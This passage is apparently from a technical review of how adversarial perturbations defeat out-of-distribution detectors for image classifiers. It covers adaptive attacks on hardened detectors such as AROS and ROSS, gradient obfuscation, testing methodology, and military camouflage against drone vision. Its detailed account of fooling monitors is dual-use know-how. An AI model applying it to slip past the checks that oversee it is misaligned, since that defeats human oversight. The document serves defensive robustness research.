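An AUROC far below 50% means that the ranking has reversed. At 3.8%, an altered unfamiliar image scores higher than a genuine familiar one in about 96 comparisons out of 100. Also raising an alarm when a score is suspiciously high would catch only opponents who did not know about the upper limit. The scores change continuously with the pixel values, so an opponent who knows about the limit can apply just enough of the perturbation to put the score in the middle of the familiar range.

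The miss rates are worse than the AUROC suggests. When the attack raised the scores of unfamiliar images by changing pixels by at most 2/255, the softmax AUROC was still 57.8%, but at a false alarm rate of 5% the detector missed 92.6% of the altered images. At 8/255 it missed 99.99%. FPR95 is harder to use for attacks that lower the scores of familiar images, because its threshold depends on those scores and moves down with them. A deployed detector keeps its threshold, so the relevant measure is how many altered familiar images fall below it and trigger the fallback. The AUROC doesn't give that number and shows only that the scores fell a long way.

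On CIFAR-10, raising the scores of unfamiliar images did more damage than lowering those of familiar ones, but this is not always the case. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar set and a perturbation of 8/255, the energy score's AUROC fell to 5.2% when the attack raised unfamiliar scores and to 2.1% when it lowered familiar ones. The detectors were also weaker than on CIFAR-10 even at 2/255, where the AUROC of the softmax, energy and GEN scores was already below 50% under both attacks.

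On CIFAR-100, PRO also lost the partial resistance it had shown on CIFAR-10. With GEN as the underlying score, its AUROC at 8/255 was below 4% in both directions. The attack followed the gradient of the underlying score and did not account for PRO's own perturbations, so an attack on the complete procedure might be even stronger.

### How the evidence built up

Researchers have known about this weakness since at least 2019, when Sehwag and colleagues attacked two detectors indirectly. They changed each unfamiliar image until the classifier was confident that it belonged to a randomly chosen one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Both detectors treated high confidence as a sign of familiarity, so fooling the classifier also fooled them. One of them, ODIN, missed less than 22% of the unaltered images in every unfamiliar collection. After 100 gradient steps with a perturbation budget of 8/255, it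 missed between 69% and 82% of the altered photographs and handwritten digits. At 16/255, it missed between 97% and almost 100%.

The attack failed in two cases, which show why one should be careful about calling a detector robust because it survived an attack. On images of pure random noise, with a budget of 16/255, ODIN missed only 4.2% when it used one network design but close to 100% when it used another. The attack also had limited success against a classifier trained to spread its confidence evenly over the classes for unfamiliar images. This classifier missed at most 47.5% of the altered images in any collection, and doubling the budget made little difference.

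The second detector's miss rate did not approach 100% even when Sehwag and colleagues removed the perturbation budget. Without that limit, an opponent can replace any image with a genuine CIFAR-10 photograph, and the detector accepts 95% of those. The search therefore failed to find images that the detector would have accepted. They suspected that the network's gradients gave the search too little information. The 47.5% is best read as a lower bound on the miss rate an opponent could achieve.

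An opponent may not need exact gradients. Sehwag and colleagues attacked the content-moderation service using gradients estimated from the class probabilities it returned. They started with 30 harmless images of digits, clothing and noise, and made the service assign every image to each of its four objectionable categories. This took 3,000 queries on average, and the mean confidence was 0.7. The experiment did not include a novelty detector, but the attack raised the kind of confidence that a softmax detector relies on.

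Larger networks have become much better at detecting natural novelty, but small adversarial perturbations can still fool them. In *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, Fort (2022) tested a large vision transformer with CIFAR-100 as the familiar images and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar ones. The Mahalanobis score separated them with an AUROC of 98.0%, slightly better than the human benchmark of about 96%. Fort then used the gradient of the detector's own score to make 128 unfamiliar images look more familiar. Changes of at most 1/255, a single brightness level, reduced the AUROC to 41.3%. For the softmax score, the AUROC fell from 94.3% to 27.5%.

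A variant called the relative Mahalanobis score, which subtracts the distance from an image to the training set as a whole, held up better, falling from 97.1% to 71.8%. Averaging the relative scores of two networks raised the figure under attack to 78.6%, even though the attack targeted the average. A more careful attack could lower these figures further, because Fort ran the search for at most 30 steps and recorded the scores when the change reached 1/255, instead of looking for the most damaging change within that limit. When the unfamiliar images were house numbers, the relative score fell to 43.2% and the ordinary one to 34.5%, so most of the relative score's advantage disappeared. House numbers look very different from CIFAR-100, which makes them easy to detect under natural conditions, but this gave no extra protection in the experiment.

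### Detectors built on vision-language models

Detectors that compare an image with class names have the same weakness. Most of them use CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions. Fort gave CLIP the names of the familiar and unfamiliar classes, and scored each image by its best match among the familiar names minus its best match among the unfamiliar ones. The detector's AUROC fell from 94.7% without an attack to less than 10% with a perturbation of 1/255, the worst result of any detector Fort tested. Knowing the names of the unfamiliar classes helps a lot with naturally unfamiliar images, but the names are only part of the formula for S, and an attacker can alter the image to maximise the whole formula.

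An attack can work without using the detector's score. *Adapting Contrastive Language-Image Pretrained (CLIP) Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) describes an attack that changes an unfamiliar image until its features match those of a familiar one. Changes invisible to people lowered the AUROC of a very large CLIP model from 86.2% to 50.3%. This is less dramatic than Fort's result but no better for the defender. Maximising a score pushes images beyond the familiar range, whereas matching features places them inside it, where their scores look ordinary. If the match is close, every detector that uses only those features will give the two images nearly the same score, whatever its formula.

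In *Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer* (2026), a 100-step attack with a budget of 4/255 reduced a smaller CLIP model's classification accuracy from 63.7% to 0.0%. The experiment did not measure OOD detection, but CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with class names, and a name-based detector uses the same comparisons to calculate its score. An attacker who can change these comparisons this much can probably control the detector's input too.

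### When the attack targets only the classifier

Many tests that appear to measure a detector's robustness use images designed to fool only the classifier. *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors* (Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) tested whether 16 detectors flagged familiar images that had been altered to make a classifier mislabel them. For ImageNet photographs and a ResNet-50 classifier, the alterations were made using projected gradient descent (PGD) with a budget of 4/255, which caused mislabelling almost every time.

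The energy score had an AUROC of 0.1% and the softmax score 4.1%, so the altered images looked more familiar than the originals in nearly every comparison. This is probably because PGD keeps increasing the classifier's confidence in the wrong answer after the label changes. But the Mahalanobis score reached 99.95%, apparently because the same attack had moved the features far from every class average.

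The attack behind this near-perfect result made no attempt to keep the feature distance small, so the result does not show that the Mahalanobis score withstands attack. When Fort's attack did target that distance, it brought the AUROC below chance with a quarter of the budget, although on a different network and different images. Lorenz and colleagues also tried DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label, and the Mahalanobis score's AUROC on the same classifier was 49.2%. The energy score reached 63.8%, somewhat better than against PGD, because the images had barely crossed the boundary and the classifier was less confident about them. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026), which uses CLIP to recognise attacked images, also found DeepFool's images among the hardest to tell from clean ones.

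In *Adversarial Attack Detection using Normalizing Flows*, a bachelor thesis from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, Gasimov (2026) built a runtime monitor for traffic sign classifiers around a density model of ordinary sign images. The experiments covered six classifier designs and four collections of signs (German, American, Slovenian and computer-generated). One version of the monitor modelled only the pixels, while the other also modelled features from inside the classifier. Gasimov reports that the pixel version detected attacks well but that adding the features made detection much worse. The attack had given each sign the internal features of the wrong class, which the density model scored as natural.

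This agrees with the results for scores based on logits, since a detector that uses the classifier's internal values is affected by whatever the attack does to them. The pixel version succeeded even though density models had earlier failed on house numbers, partly because those models favour smooth images and an adversarial perturbation adds fine grain. The budget was also large, at 0.1 or about 25/255, more than three times the usual 8/255. The main reason is that the attack's objective included only the classifier's error, not the monitor's score. Gasimov lists vulnerability to adaptive opponents with full access among the limitations. Such an opponent can add the density model's score to the objective, because that model also has a gradient.

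### From small images to a vehicle's camera

Fort's experiments suggest that images from a real camera would be easier to attack than the 32 by 32 pixel images that supply much of this evidence. The vision transformer takes inputs of 384 by 384 pixels, so the software first enlarges each small image. Fort compared an attack on the enlarged image with an attack on the original, both limited to 1/255.

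| Score | Without attack (AUROC, %) | Attack at 32 × 32 | Attack at 384 × 384 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 98.0 | 93.1 | 41.3 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 97.1 | 90.1 | 71.8 |

The linear example helps explain the difference. Enlarging the image turns each original pixel into a block of roughly 12 by 12 pixels. An opponent who can alter the enlarged image can set each value separately and make all the contributions add up, whereas one who can alter only the small image has to change the whole block together, so positive and negative weights within it partly cancel. The comparison at low resolution used only 32 images, but the gap is large.

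A frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels in three colours has about 6.2 million values, some 2,000 times as many as a CIFAR image. If the system shrinks the frame before analysing it, the size of the network's input matters more than the size of the frame. Results on small images give no reason to expect a detector with a larger input to be safer.

Other parts of the set-up favour the opponent. The attack writes exact values into the image after the camera has recorded it, which on a vehicle would mean controlling the camera's software or the connection between the camera and the network. An opponent with that much control could replace the whole frame with a recording of an ordinary road, and a novelty detector that processes each image separately would have no basis for flagging it. Keeping the perturbation small matters mainly when people also look at the images, or when the opponent supplies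 images to a system but cannot replace its input entirely. Someone who can only change objects in front of the camera cannot set individual pixel values, and has to cope with changes in light, distance and angle.

The benchmarks also test single pictures. If an alarm depends on evidence from many frames, the opponent has to keep the score high as long as the unfamiliar object is in view. To repeat a 40-step attack on every frame at ten frames a second, the opponent would have to compute 400 gradients a second. A perturbation prepared in advance would avoid computing gradients during the attack, but it would have to work on frames the opponent had not yet seen.

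Most of the attacked scores belong to classifiers. The network that estimates a taxiing aircraft's distance from the centre line has no classes, so it has no softmax probabilities or logits from which to calculate an energy score. A detector for such a network would have to use feature distances, reconstruction errors or densities. Fort's results for the Mahalanobis score are the closest comparison, but that score measures distances to the averages of known classes, which the taxiing network does not have.

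## Do hardened detectors survive an opponent who adapts to them?

Undefended familiarity scores collapse under perturbations of a few brightness levels, so researchers have tried to build more robust detectors, mainly in two ways. One trains the network on attacked images so that it learns to judge them correctly. The other leaves the network unchanged and scores many noisy copies of each image, which weakens the effect of a carefully tuned perturbation. Both have produced much better results under attack, but it is harder to establish how much of the improvement would remain against an adaptive attack, one designed for the particular defence.

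### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training puts an attack inside the training process. At each step, the software runs a short PGD attack to find the perturbation within the budget that raises the network's error most, then adjusts the network to reduce its error on the perturbed image. If J(x, y) is the error on image x with correct label y, training looks for the network parameters that

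minimise the average of max J(x + δ, y), with the maximum over all |δᵢ| ≤ ε

This makes a classifier more robust on familiar images, but the network never sees an unfamiliar one. ALOE, the detector that Chen and colleagues proposed in 2020, therefore adds a second term for a collection of outliers, which are images of things outside the known classes. Training attacks the outliers too, and teaches the network to spread its confidence evenly over all K classes when it sees one:

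λ × the average over outliers of max J(x + δ, u), where u gives each class a probability of 1/K

The constant λ sets the weight given to the outliers. If training succeeds, an attacked stop sign still gets high confidence and an attacked mailbox still gets low confidence.

ATOM, from the same group, selects the outliers that are most informative for training instead of picking them at random.

*Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* introduces ATD, a detector that addresses a limitation of both. A training collection contains only a few of the unfamiliar things that an opponent might use, and ALOE's strategy works well only if the collection resembles them. ATD trains a discriminator, a network that only distinguishes familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, on features from a separate network that is already hardened. Some of the unfamiliar examples are real outliers, which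 are attacked during training. The rest come from a generator, another network that learns to produce features the discriminator will classify as familiar. Training does not perturb these generated features because the generator is already trained to fool the discriminator.

A two-dimensional toy example in the same paper shows that the two kinds of protection can conflict. Training against attacks on the familiar points left a wider margin around them, which guards against induced alarms. Training against attacks on the outliers moved the boundary closer to the familiar points, which guards against evasion. A detector cannot have a generous margin on both sides where familiar and unfamiliar points lie close together.

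The early evaluations were lenient. Chen and colleagues tested ALOE with a perturbation budget of only 1/255, and the tests of ATOM attacked only the unfamiliar images. Developers of some other hardened detectors attacked the classifier but not the detector's score. *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* repeated the tests with PGD attacks on the complete detector and a budget of 8/255. Almost all the earlier defences then did worse than chance at telling familiar images from unfamiliar ones.

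### AROS and stable dynamics

Mirzaei and Mathis (2024) report a much larger gain for their detector, AROS, in *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings*. They first use adversarial training to train a classifier on familiar images alone. They then fit a bell-shaped distribution to the features of each class and draw artificial "unfamiliar" features from its low-probability regions, so AROS needs no outlier images. Finally, they train a neural ordinary differential equation (neural ODE) and a final layer to separate the real features from the artificial ones.

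A neural ODE treats the features as the starting position z of a moving point. A learned function h gives the point's velocity, dz/dt = h(z), and the detector uses the point's position after a fixed time, which is 5 units in AROS. An equilibrium is a position where the velocity is zero. It is Lyapunov stable if points that start close to it stay close. Under a slightly stronger condition, they also return to it. For example, the one-dimensional equation dz/dt = −2(z − z*) shrinks any displacement from the equilibrium z* by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, in 5 units of time.

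AROS tries to give familiar and unfamiliar features separate equilibria of this kind, so that the displacement caused by an attack dies out before the detector classifies the input. Penalties in the training objective push the velocity at the training features towards zero and the matrix of derivatives of h towards a form that guarantees stability. In that form, every diagonal entry is negative and larger in absolute value than the absolute values of the other entries in its row combined. The final layer keeps the two groups of equilibria apart.

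Mirzaei and Mathis compared AROS with the earlier detectors on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with one dataset as the familiar images and the other as the unfamiliar ones. They attacked both kinds of image, with a perturbation budget of 8/255, and targeted each detector's own score. The table gives each detector's AUROC in per cent without an attack and its lowest AUROC under any of three attacks: PGD with 1,000 steps and two automated attack suites, AutoAttack and Adaptive AutoAttack.

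| Detector | Unfamiliar training examples | CIFAR-10 familiar, no attack | Lowest under attack | CIFAR-100 familiar, no attack | Lowest under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATOM | selected outliers | 94.2 | 0.0 | 87.5 | 0.0 |
| ALOE | outliers | 78.8 | 11.5 | 43.6 | 0.0 |
| ATD | outliers and generated features | 82.0 | 34.8 | 57.5 | 9.4 |
| AROS | artificial features | 88.2 | 76.4 | 74.3 | 65.2 |

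Of the detectors in the table, ATOM performs best without an attack and worst under one. Only AROS stays above chance under attack, but its miss rate would still be too high for a vehicle that relied on it alone. Under the PGD attack, with the threshold set to accept 95% of the attacked familiar images, AROS missed 45.2% of the unfamiliar images when CIFAR-10 supplied the familiar ones and 67.8% when CIFAR-100 did.

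The figures for the older detectors need some caution. Mirzaei and Mathis ran or compiled all of them, and their test is harder than the original ones. ATD's original test included handwritten digits, which look nothing like CIFAR-10 images. Even before any attack, ALOE's AUROC is 43.6%, which is below chance, so the version they tested may not have been well tuned. Another of their tables gives ALOE and ATD identical results on two unfamiliar collections whichever set was familiar, which looks like a copying error.

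### Why measured robustness can disappear

Earlier defences also looked strong until someone designed an attack for them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner examined ten published methods for detecting adversarial images and bypassed them all by writing new attack objectives that took the detectors into account. Tramèr and colleagues broke more defences in 2020, again by tuning the attack to each one.

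Often the defence had made successful attacks harder to find without making them rarer. PGD follows the gradient, so it fails when the gradient is misleading, even if a damaging perturbation exists nearby. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) credits Athalye and colleagues with identifying this problem, called obfuscated gradients, and three forms of it. A step such as rounding can leave no usable gradient. Random noise in the defence can change the gradient each time it is computed. A very long calculation can make the gradient extremely small or extremely large.

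An attacker can deal with rounding by computing the gradient as if a smooth function replaced the rounding step, which is called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). To deal with random noise, the attacker can average the gradient over many draws of the noise, which is called expectation over transformation (EOT). According to the same review, AutoAttack, which combines several attacks with and without gradients, has since become the minimum expected test for a defence.

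Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) re-tested nine classifier defences that adjust the image or the model at run time, in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*. All nine were less robust than their papers had reported. One classifier's accuracy under attack fell from a reported 51.02% to 3.7%, and another's from 65.07% to 12.6%. Four of the defences made an already hardened classifier slightly worse.

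Mirzaei and Mathis took AROS's stability penalties from SODEF, one of those four. Kang (2021) argued in *Stable Neural ODE with Lyapunov-Stable Equilibrium Points for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks* that a slightly perturbed input would converge to the same solution as the original. Adding SODEF to a hardened CIFAR-10 classifier reportedly raised its accuracy under attack from 53.69% to 57.76%.

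Part of the original evaluation used AutoAttack to create images against the classifier without SODEF, then tested them on the version with it. When AutoAttack fails to fool a model, it returns the original image. The classifier was already hard to fool, so most of the test images were unaltered. Croce and colleagues instead ran a PGD variant for 100 steps on every image, with several objectives, and kept the perturbed result whether or not it fooled the classifier without SODEF. On 1,000 images, SODEF's accuracy under the transferred attack fell from 60.9% to 52.2%, compared with 53.9% for the classifier alone. SODEF therefore no longer improved accuracy, though the difference from the classifier alone is too small to show that it did harm.

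This was a test of SODEF as a classifier, not of AROS, but AROS may have the same weakness. In Mirzaei and Mathis's own experiments with CIFAR-10 as the familiar set, removing the stability penalties reduced AROS's AUROC under PGD from 80.1% to 17.6%. Nearly all of its robustness therefore depends on the component it shares with SODEF.

They also kept the penalties but replaced the hardened classifier with an ordinarily trained one, and the AUROC under attack was still 56.7%. This is surprisingly high, because an opponent facing an undefended network can usually give an unfamiliar image almost the same features as a familiar one, as in the feature-matching attack on CLIP. The neural ODE would then give both images almost the same score, however stable its equilibria are, because the altered image's features would settle at the wrong equilibrium. A plausible explanation is that the search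 missed perturbations that would have succeeded.

Neural ODEs can defeat PGD, a gradient-based attack, without necessarily stopping other attacks. *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients* (2020) proposed a provably stable network and found it about as robust as adversarially trained ones, but suggested that the numerical solver might be hiding the gradient. Some solvers choose their own step sizes, and the error they tolerate in doing so can make PGD fail. One solver the paper names, DOPRI5, is a fifth-order Runge–Kutta method. AROS also uses a fifth-order Runge–Kutta method, although Mirzaei and Mathis do not specify which one.

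Some evidence suggests that hidden gradients are not the whole explanation for AROS's results. If they were, one might expect random search and transfer attacks to do much better than PGD. AutoAttack, which includes a random search that needs no gradients, lowered AROS's AUROC to 78.9%, only about one point further than PGD had. Three transfer attacks did worse than PGD, leaving the AUROC between 82% and 85% even with double the usual budget. But random search and transfer are often weak, and Adaptive AutoAttack is an automated method that was not designed specifically for AROS. A more informative test would follow the example of Croce and colleagues by attacking the feature extractor alone until an unfamiliar image has familiar features, then running the complete detector on the result. Until AROS has passed such a test, 76% is best read as an upper limit on its worst-case AUROC rather than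 an estimate of it.

### Smoothing the score with noise

Adversarial training is expensive. Mirzaei and Mathis report about 30 hours of computing for all three stages on CIFAR-10 and 430 hours on ImageNet. ROSS, the method that Stoica and colleagues propose, can be added to a network that is already trained. It takes any existing familiarity score, called the base score, and processes each image as follows:

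1. Make 25 copies of the image and add different random noise to each. The noise has a standard deviation σ of 0.1 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1.
2. Compute the base score of every copy.
3. Take the median of the 25 scores, M.
4. Measure how much the scores vary, using the median absolute deviation D. This is the median distance of the individual scores from M.
5. Compare M with a gate G, the value that 95% of familiar validation images exceed. If M is below G, the final score is simply M. If M is above G, the image gets a bonus for stability:

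S(x) = G + (M − G) × (1 + 0.05/D)

The bonus is based on an observation that the scores of unfamiliar images tend to vary more under noise. If G is 4, an image with M = 5 and D = 0.1 gets a final score of 5.5, while one with M = 5 and D = 0.01 gets 10. An image with M = 3 gets 3 regardless of its stability. The gate withholds the bonus from low scores because some very unfamiliar images have low scores that hardly vary, and an unconditional bonus would make them look familiar.

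For a system with a single threshold, the bonus may make no difference. The final score reaches G exactly when the median does, so if engineers set the threshold τ at G, which corresponds to a false alarm rate of about 5%, ROSS gives the same verdicts as the median alone. The bonus can change verdicts only at higher thresholds, which cause more false alarms. Consistent with this, the published miss rate on CIFAR-100 is about 69.5% for both the median alone and ROSS. On CIFAR-10 the rates differ, at 53.8% for the median and 45.8% for ROSS, presumably because the test threshold differed from the G set on validation images.

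The median score of the noisy copies provides most of the defence against an attack. Some perturbations succeed by moving the image to a narrow peak in the score, and noise moves most of the copies off that peak. But smoothing gives no protection if the score changes almost linearly over the range of the noise. The noise then raises the scores of some copies and lowers those of others, so the median stays at the score the opponent produced.

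The table shows how the amount of noise affects AUROC (%), with CIFAR-10 as the familiar set and GEN as the base score. The attack raises the scores of unfamiliar images.

| Noise σ | No attack | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 91.15 | 77.65 | 55.65 | 18.94 |
| 0.05 | 89.55 | 79.34 | 66.65 | 43.85 |
| 0.1 | 84.72 | 78.78 | 71.62 | 54.32 |
| 0.25 | 58.84 | 57.71 | 57.21 | 50.46 |

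More noise improves performance against strong attacks but reduces it on ordinary images. Without an attack, increasing σ from 0.025 to the recommended 0.1 lowers AUROC by more than six points and raises the miss rate at a 5% false alarm rate from 32% to 46%. At σ = 0.25, the detector is only slightly better than chance with or without an attack, because the noise hides much of the image.

Stoica and colleagues tested ROSS at σ = 0.1 with four base scores and with attacks in both directions. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, the AUROC was 51–59%, which is close to chance but far above the 3–36% for the same scores without ROSS. When the attack raised the scores of unfamiliar images, ROSS missed 82–94% of them. On CIFAR-100, the AUROC was 38–45%, worse than chance. ROSS is more useful against small perturbations. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, its AUROC was 78–81%, and attacks in the two directions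 did about equal damage. That balance is an advantage over earlier methods such as PRO, which resists attacks in one direction better than in the other.

These figures come from attacks on the base score, not on ROSS itself. Stoica and colleagues argue this is the stronger attack, because the base score has an exact gradient while an attack on ROSS must average over random noise. They also tried an EOT attack on ROSS, but the AUROC was about three points higher than under the ordinary attack. That test used only 5 noisy copies and a budget of 4/255, so there is no comparable result for the recommended 25 copies or for 8/255.

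The weaker result also suggests that the EOT attack was far from optimal. An opponent who knows about ROSS can always use the perturbation that works on the base score, so a well-optimised attack on ROSS should do at least as much damage as that perturbation does. Such an attack might start from that perturbation and improve it using many more draws of the noise. The published AUROC is therefore another upper limit on ROSS's performance against an adaptive opponent. Stoica and colleagues describe ROSS as a first line of defence and suggest that adversarially trained detectors may do better against stronger attacks.

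### How to test a hardened detector

These cases suggest that, for a test to be convincing, testers should state the perturbation budget, what the opponent knows and what counts as success before running any attack. ALOE's original results may have been accurate for a budget of 1/255, but they gave little indication of how it would perform at 8/255. Testers should also set the threshold τ on ordinary familiar images and keep it fixed, as a deployed system would.

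The attack should cover the complete pipeline, including any noise, rounding, solver or normalisation. If the opponent needs the perception network to make a particular mistake without triggering an alarm, testers have to attack the network and the detector together. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) tests its detector of adversarial images this way, using an attack objective that rewards a wrong classification and penalises the detector's alarm score. It counts a joint success only when the classifier is wrong and the detector raises no alarm.

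Fooling the classifier and evading the detector can be conflicting goals. On 99.8% of 1,000 images that had fooled the classifier, the change that would most increase the classifier's error pointed against the one that would most reduce the alarm score. An opponent who needs both effects may therefore find fewer usable perturbations than one who needs only one. But someone disguising an unfamiliar object may not need the classifier to assign it a particular label, and avoiding an alarm may be enough.

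Testers should measure both evasion and induced alarms, because a detector that looks robust against attacks in one direction may fail in the other.

Varying the strength of the attack helps reveal hidden gradients. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) tests a hardened classifier with 1 to 200 PGD steps and budgets from 2/255 to 64/255. More steps should make the attack more successful until the results level off, and larger budgets should keep making it more successful. If a detector still seems to work at an enormous budget, the attack has probably failed to find inputs that would fool it, as happened when Sehwag and colleagues removed the limit on the budget. Mirzaei and Mathis tested AROS at up to 16/255, where its AUROC was 70.3%. Increasing the budget until detection failed would have been a useful check.

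Testers can also check a full-access attack by running attacks that transfer from another model or use only queries. These have less information, so they should normally do less damage. If one does more, the full-access attack is flawed and its results overstate the detector's robustness. A failed query attack is much less informative, especially if the tester allowed only a few queries.

Finally, the headline figure should be the worst result, even when it comes from a simple attack. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) tested a hardened detector of manufacturing defects at 8/255 on two datasets. On MVTec-AD, its AUROC was 97.7% without an attack, 76.2% under standard PGD and 67.1% under an adaptive attack that combined EOT and BPDA. On VisA, its AUROC was slightly lower under standard PGD (61.8%) than under the adaptive attack (62.5%). The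 adaptive attack had access to everything standard PGD used and more, so the VisA result shows that it can also miss damaging perturbations.

Combining the attacks image by image is better still. If attack A gets past the detector on 10% of images and attack B on a different 10%, an opponent who can try both succeeds on 20%. Reporting only one attack's success rate would halve the apparent risk.

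### What 300 failed attacks prove

Suppose a test team attacks a detector 300 times and never gets past it. If each attempt had an independent probability p of success, the probability of 300 failures would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which equals 5% when p is about 0.01. The team can therefore say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 1%. For n failures and no successes, this upper limit is approximately 3/n. A single success in 300 attempts would raise it to about 1.6%.

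An upper limit of 1% on the attack success rate is weak protection against an opponent who can keep trying. If the true rate were 1%, 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success. To lower the limit to one in 1,000, the team would need about 3,000 failed attempts and no successes. To lower it to one in 10,000, they would need about 30,000.

The trials also have to be independent. Ten random starts on the same image are closer to one trial than to ten, and so are ten consecutive frames of a video. If the 300 attempts were ten starts on each of 30 images, it would be safer to count them as 30 trials, which gives a limit of about 10%.

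The calculation applies only to the attacks and images that the team sampled. It assumes that future attempts will come from the same distribution as the tested ones, but an opponent who adapts to the detector will deliberately use a different one. In the first transfer test of SODEF, on 1,000 images, accuracy was 60.9%, with a 95% margin of error of about three percentage points. A better choice of transferred images reduced accuracy to 52.2%, well outside that range. A larger sample would have narrowed the margin for the first attack, but it could not have accounted for an attack that nobody had yet tried.

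## Can camouflage, patches and decoys pass as familiar in the field?

In the field, an opponent can usually change only the objects in front of the camera. The opponent loses the fine control that makes digital perturbations effective, but can make larger changes. Paint can alter every pixel of a lorry by far more than 8/255.

Dazzle paint, a pattern of bold stripes or swirls, makes an object look unfamiliar to a perception system. Camouflage netting or a printed patch can make the system miss the object altogether, so that only a familiar background remains. A decoy looks like a familiar object but is something else.

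### What there is to score

Systems that look for vehicles or people usually contain an object detector, a network that draws boxes around likely objects. It gives each candidate box an objectness score, which expresses its confidence that the box contains an object at all, and discards boxes that score below a threshold κ. An OOD detector can then work on the whole frame (image level) or on each remaining box (object level). At object level, it raises an alarm if

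S(b) < τ for at least one box b whose objectness score is at least κ

If no box reaches κ, the out-of-distribution detector has nothing to score and flags nothing, however high the engineers set τ. An opponent who can hide an object from the object detector therefore does not need to fool the familiarity score.

An image-level detector can score every frame, but a single object may hardly affect the score. A lorry that covers 60 by 25 pixels takes up 0.07% of a 1,920 by 1,080 frame. If the rest of the frame shows an ordinary road, strange paint on the lorry would change the score very little unless the detector gave that region extra weight.

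| Physical measure | Image-level score | Object-level score |
|---|---|---|
| Dazzle paint | Little change if the object is small | Probably low if the object still gets a box; otherwise none |
| Concealment, or a patch that hides the object | High, though a large patch might lower it | None, because there is no box |
| Decoy | High | High |

These entries follow from how the detectors work. No published field trial appears to have recorded an OOD detector's score for a painted vehicle, a printed patch or a decoy, although military programmes may have run such trials without releasing the results. The published experiments tested object detectors, trackers and other kinds of monitor.

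### Striped lorries in Ukraine

In 2026, pictures appeared of Russian military lorries in Ukraine with vivid black and white stripes. RFE/RL reported that the pictures emerged as Ukraine stepped up drone strikes on Russian supply vehicles up to 200 kilometres behind the front. One drone used in this campaign, the US-made Hornet, reportedly carries out the attack itself after an operator selects an object, which AI may have flagged. A later picture showed a lorry with swirls instead of stripes. According to an *Economist* article that Infobae published in Spanish, some Russian drones also carry dazzle patterns, presumably to confuse Ukrainian interceptor drones.

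Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, told RFE/RL that the paint pushes the vehicles "out of distribution", because they no longer look like the classifier's training images. Geert De Cubber, a robotics specialist at Belgium's military academy, agreed that patterns missing from the training data would affect a drone's object detector. He added that military models have to stay narrow so that a model trained to recognise military buses does not label school buses as military. That narrowness presumably also makes it easier to alter a military vehicle so that the model no longer recognises it.

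Other specialists see almost no point in using dazzle paint against machine vision. Ukrainian analysts cited in УНИАН's *Камуфляж "под зебру" может обмануть украинские дроны*, a Russian-language report by a Ukrainian news agency, argue that dazzle was meant to mislead optical rangefinders, which work differently, and that it worked only for large ships at long distances. But a new pattern might still disrupt a neural network, even though dazzle was designed for another purpose.

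Defence Express, a Ukrainian publication quoted in Vesti.bg's *Тактика от 100 години*, raises a more practical objection. Human operators still help choose targets, and an operator with a thermal camera might not notice the stripes. The paint could then affect only the part of the system that uses ordinary cameras.

No public measurement settles the disagreement. A useful test would present striped and plain lorries to the same system at the same distances and report how often it detected each. Counts of destroyed lorries would not be enough without a record of how many of each kind the drones had flown over. Brave1, a Ukrainian government body that promotes military technology, told RFE/RL that it was continuously adapting to new camouflage but would not discuss specifics. The spread of the paint shows only that some Russian units think it is worth trying.

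If Humphreys is right, an OOD detector could help catch striped lorries. The object detector would draw a box around the lorry, the OOD detector would give the box a low familiarity score, and the alarm would pass the decision to a human operator, who Humphreys says can easily see through the disguise. The paint would then take up some of the operator's attention but not hide the lorry. It would still protect the lorry if the object detector drew no box, or if operators had too many alarms to check, which becomes more likely as each operator supervises more drones.

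Humphreys expects any particular pattern to work only briefly. Developers would need to retrain the classifier on thousands of images of painted vehicles, and the other side could then change the pattern and start the cycle again. A simulation with radar images supports the idea that retraining can counter a particular pattern. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the US research organisation RAND, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues added the bright echo of a metal corner reflector to the centre of each vehicle. A network's mean average precision (mAP), which measures how well it locates and names objects, fell from 57% to 32%, then recovered to 56% after retraining with the reflectors present.

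Retraining would also change what counts as familiar. An OOD detector rebuilt on images of striped lorries should stop flagging them, but a decoy with the same stripes might then score as familiar too.

### Tyres on aircraft

In 2023, observers noticed car tyres on the wings of valuable Russian aircraft. The following year Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, called this a "classic unclassified example" of concealment. She said many computer vision models have difficulty recognising a plane with tyres on its wings, according to RFE/RL, which gives no error rates and does not name the models.

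Tyres combine two of the effects by covering features that a network expects, such as the smooth surface of a wing, and adding others that it doesn't. An object-level OOD detector might flag the unusual contents if the object detector still draws a box around the aircraft, but it will raise no alarm if the tyres prevent the box from appearing. Moore's description fits both outcomes. Which one occurs depends on the network, so a person who finds the aircraft strange can't tell from that whether a detector would flag it.

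### Printed patches seen from the air

*Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021) describes one of the first real-world demonstrations of adversarial patches against a network that finds cars from above. Earlier aerial studies had not printed their patches and photographed them from the air. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (2022) then tested patches in scaled-down physical scenes and found that a patch could work when placed beside its target instead of on it.

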